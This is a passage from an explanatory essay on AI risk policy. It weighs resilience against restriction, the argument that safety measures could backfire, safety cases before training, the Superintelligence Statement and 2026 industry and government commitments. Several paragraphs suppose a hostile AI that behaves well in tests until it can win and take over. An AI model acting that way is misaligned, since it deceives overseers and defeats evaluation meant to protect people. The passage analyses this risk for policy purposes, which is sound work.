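The objection is strong against a company or country stopping alone, and Karnofsky makes it himself when he defends working at Anthropic, but it is weaker against rules that apply to everyone. He told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy, because developers need to get out of the race and all follow the same rules.

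### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can calculate the risk, but they draw a different conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. Governments could strengthen cyber defences, prepare for pandemics and require developers to report incidents. These measures would be useful whether AI turned out to be ordinary or extraordinary. But restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power, and a failure at one company could affect everyone who relied on it.

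Resilience works well as a policy for harms that leave people in charge. After a cyberattack on the grid, engineers can restore the power and repair the flaw. Nobody could do that after a defeat in Karnofsky's sense, so preparation would help only if it stopped the AIs from winning. It might, since secure data centres and good defences against disease would make it harder for an AI to take over the world.

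Which policy is better depends largely on whether dangerous AI will fail in small ways first. The failures of 2026 were all small enough to recover from, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But an AI that was waiting until it could win would not fail in small ways first. Governments can also combine the two policies by requiring companies to pass outside tests without limiting how many may take them.

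### Could safety measures backfire?

Three philosophers have argued that efforts to make AI safe could increase the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. The same applies to AI if three things are true:

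- A serious failure will happen sooner or later.
- The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the more harm it will do.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until the AI is more powerful.

They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They doubt the obvious reply that safety research could improve faster than the danger grows. Every safeguard, they argue, depends at some point on fallible people or machines, and each step towards perfection is harder than the one before. Even if AI helped to defend people as much as it threatened them, a brief lapse could be disastrous once the systems were powerful enough.

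The argument is much weaker if failure is not certain. Suppose safety measures would make the first failure ten times as deadly but might also prevent it. They would still reduce the expected harm if they cut the chance of failure from 100% to below 10%. If they made the failure only twice as deadly, cutting the chance to below 50% would be enough. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, could both prevent a climber's fall and soften it.

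Some safety measures might postpone failure. Training models not to misbehave openly could remove the kind of warning that led OpenAI to pause. But this is an argument only against measures that let a company keep going without solving the underlying problem. A company that had to show its AI was safe before making it more powerful would be like a climber who had to stay near the ground, where a fall does less harm. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

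In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques could therefore encourage a launch that would not otherwise have happened. For example, a developer who would have held back at a 30% risk might go ahead once a new technique had reduced it to 10%. This is another reason to let someone other than the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

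### What the presumption would require

Governments could presume that AI is dangerous without banning it. They presume that a new medicine is unsafe until its maker has tested it, and drug companies still sell thousands of medicines. A developer of advanced AI would write a safety case before training or releasing a more capable system, and a regulator would examine it and could refuse permission. Ordinary software and weaker AI would not need a safety case.

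The difference disappears if no evidence could satisfy the regulator, so the rules would have to specify in advance what evidence would count. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, because a hostile AI might behave well until it could win. A developer could show instead that the system lacked the abilities it would need to do serious harm. That becomes harder to show as AI improves. The developer would then have to show that its controls would work even if the AI were hostile, or that researchers could examine the AI's goals directly.

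Karnofsky would prefer a pause until developers could make such a case. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want a global ban on advanced AI, including research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, falls between these positions. Its signatories, including Bengio and Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The ban would put the burden of proof on developers and also require something like the consent that Häggström wants. But it would apply only to superintelligence, and Karnofsky thinks the danger begins earlier.

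AI companies have accepted parts of the presumption. OpenAI's rule about pausing after a severe alert, for example, puts the burden on staff who want to continue. Häggström criticised Amodei's January 2026 essay for insisting on more capable AI, but in September Amodei published another, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that it called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators could supply much of the evidence for a safety case, but somebody would still need the authority to stop a company that failed to make one.

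The American government has declined to take that role. President Donald Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that cannot show its AI is safe may still go ahead.
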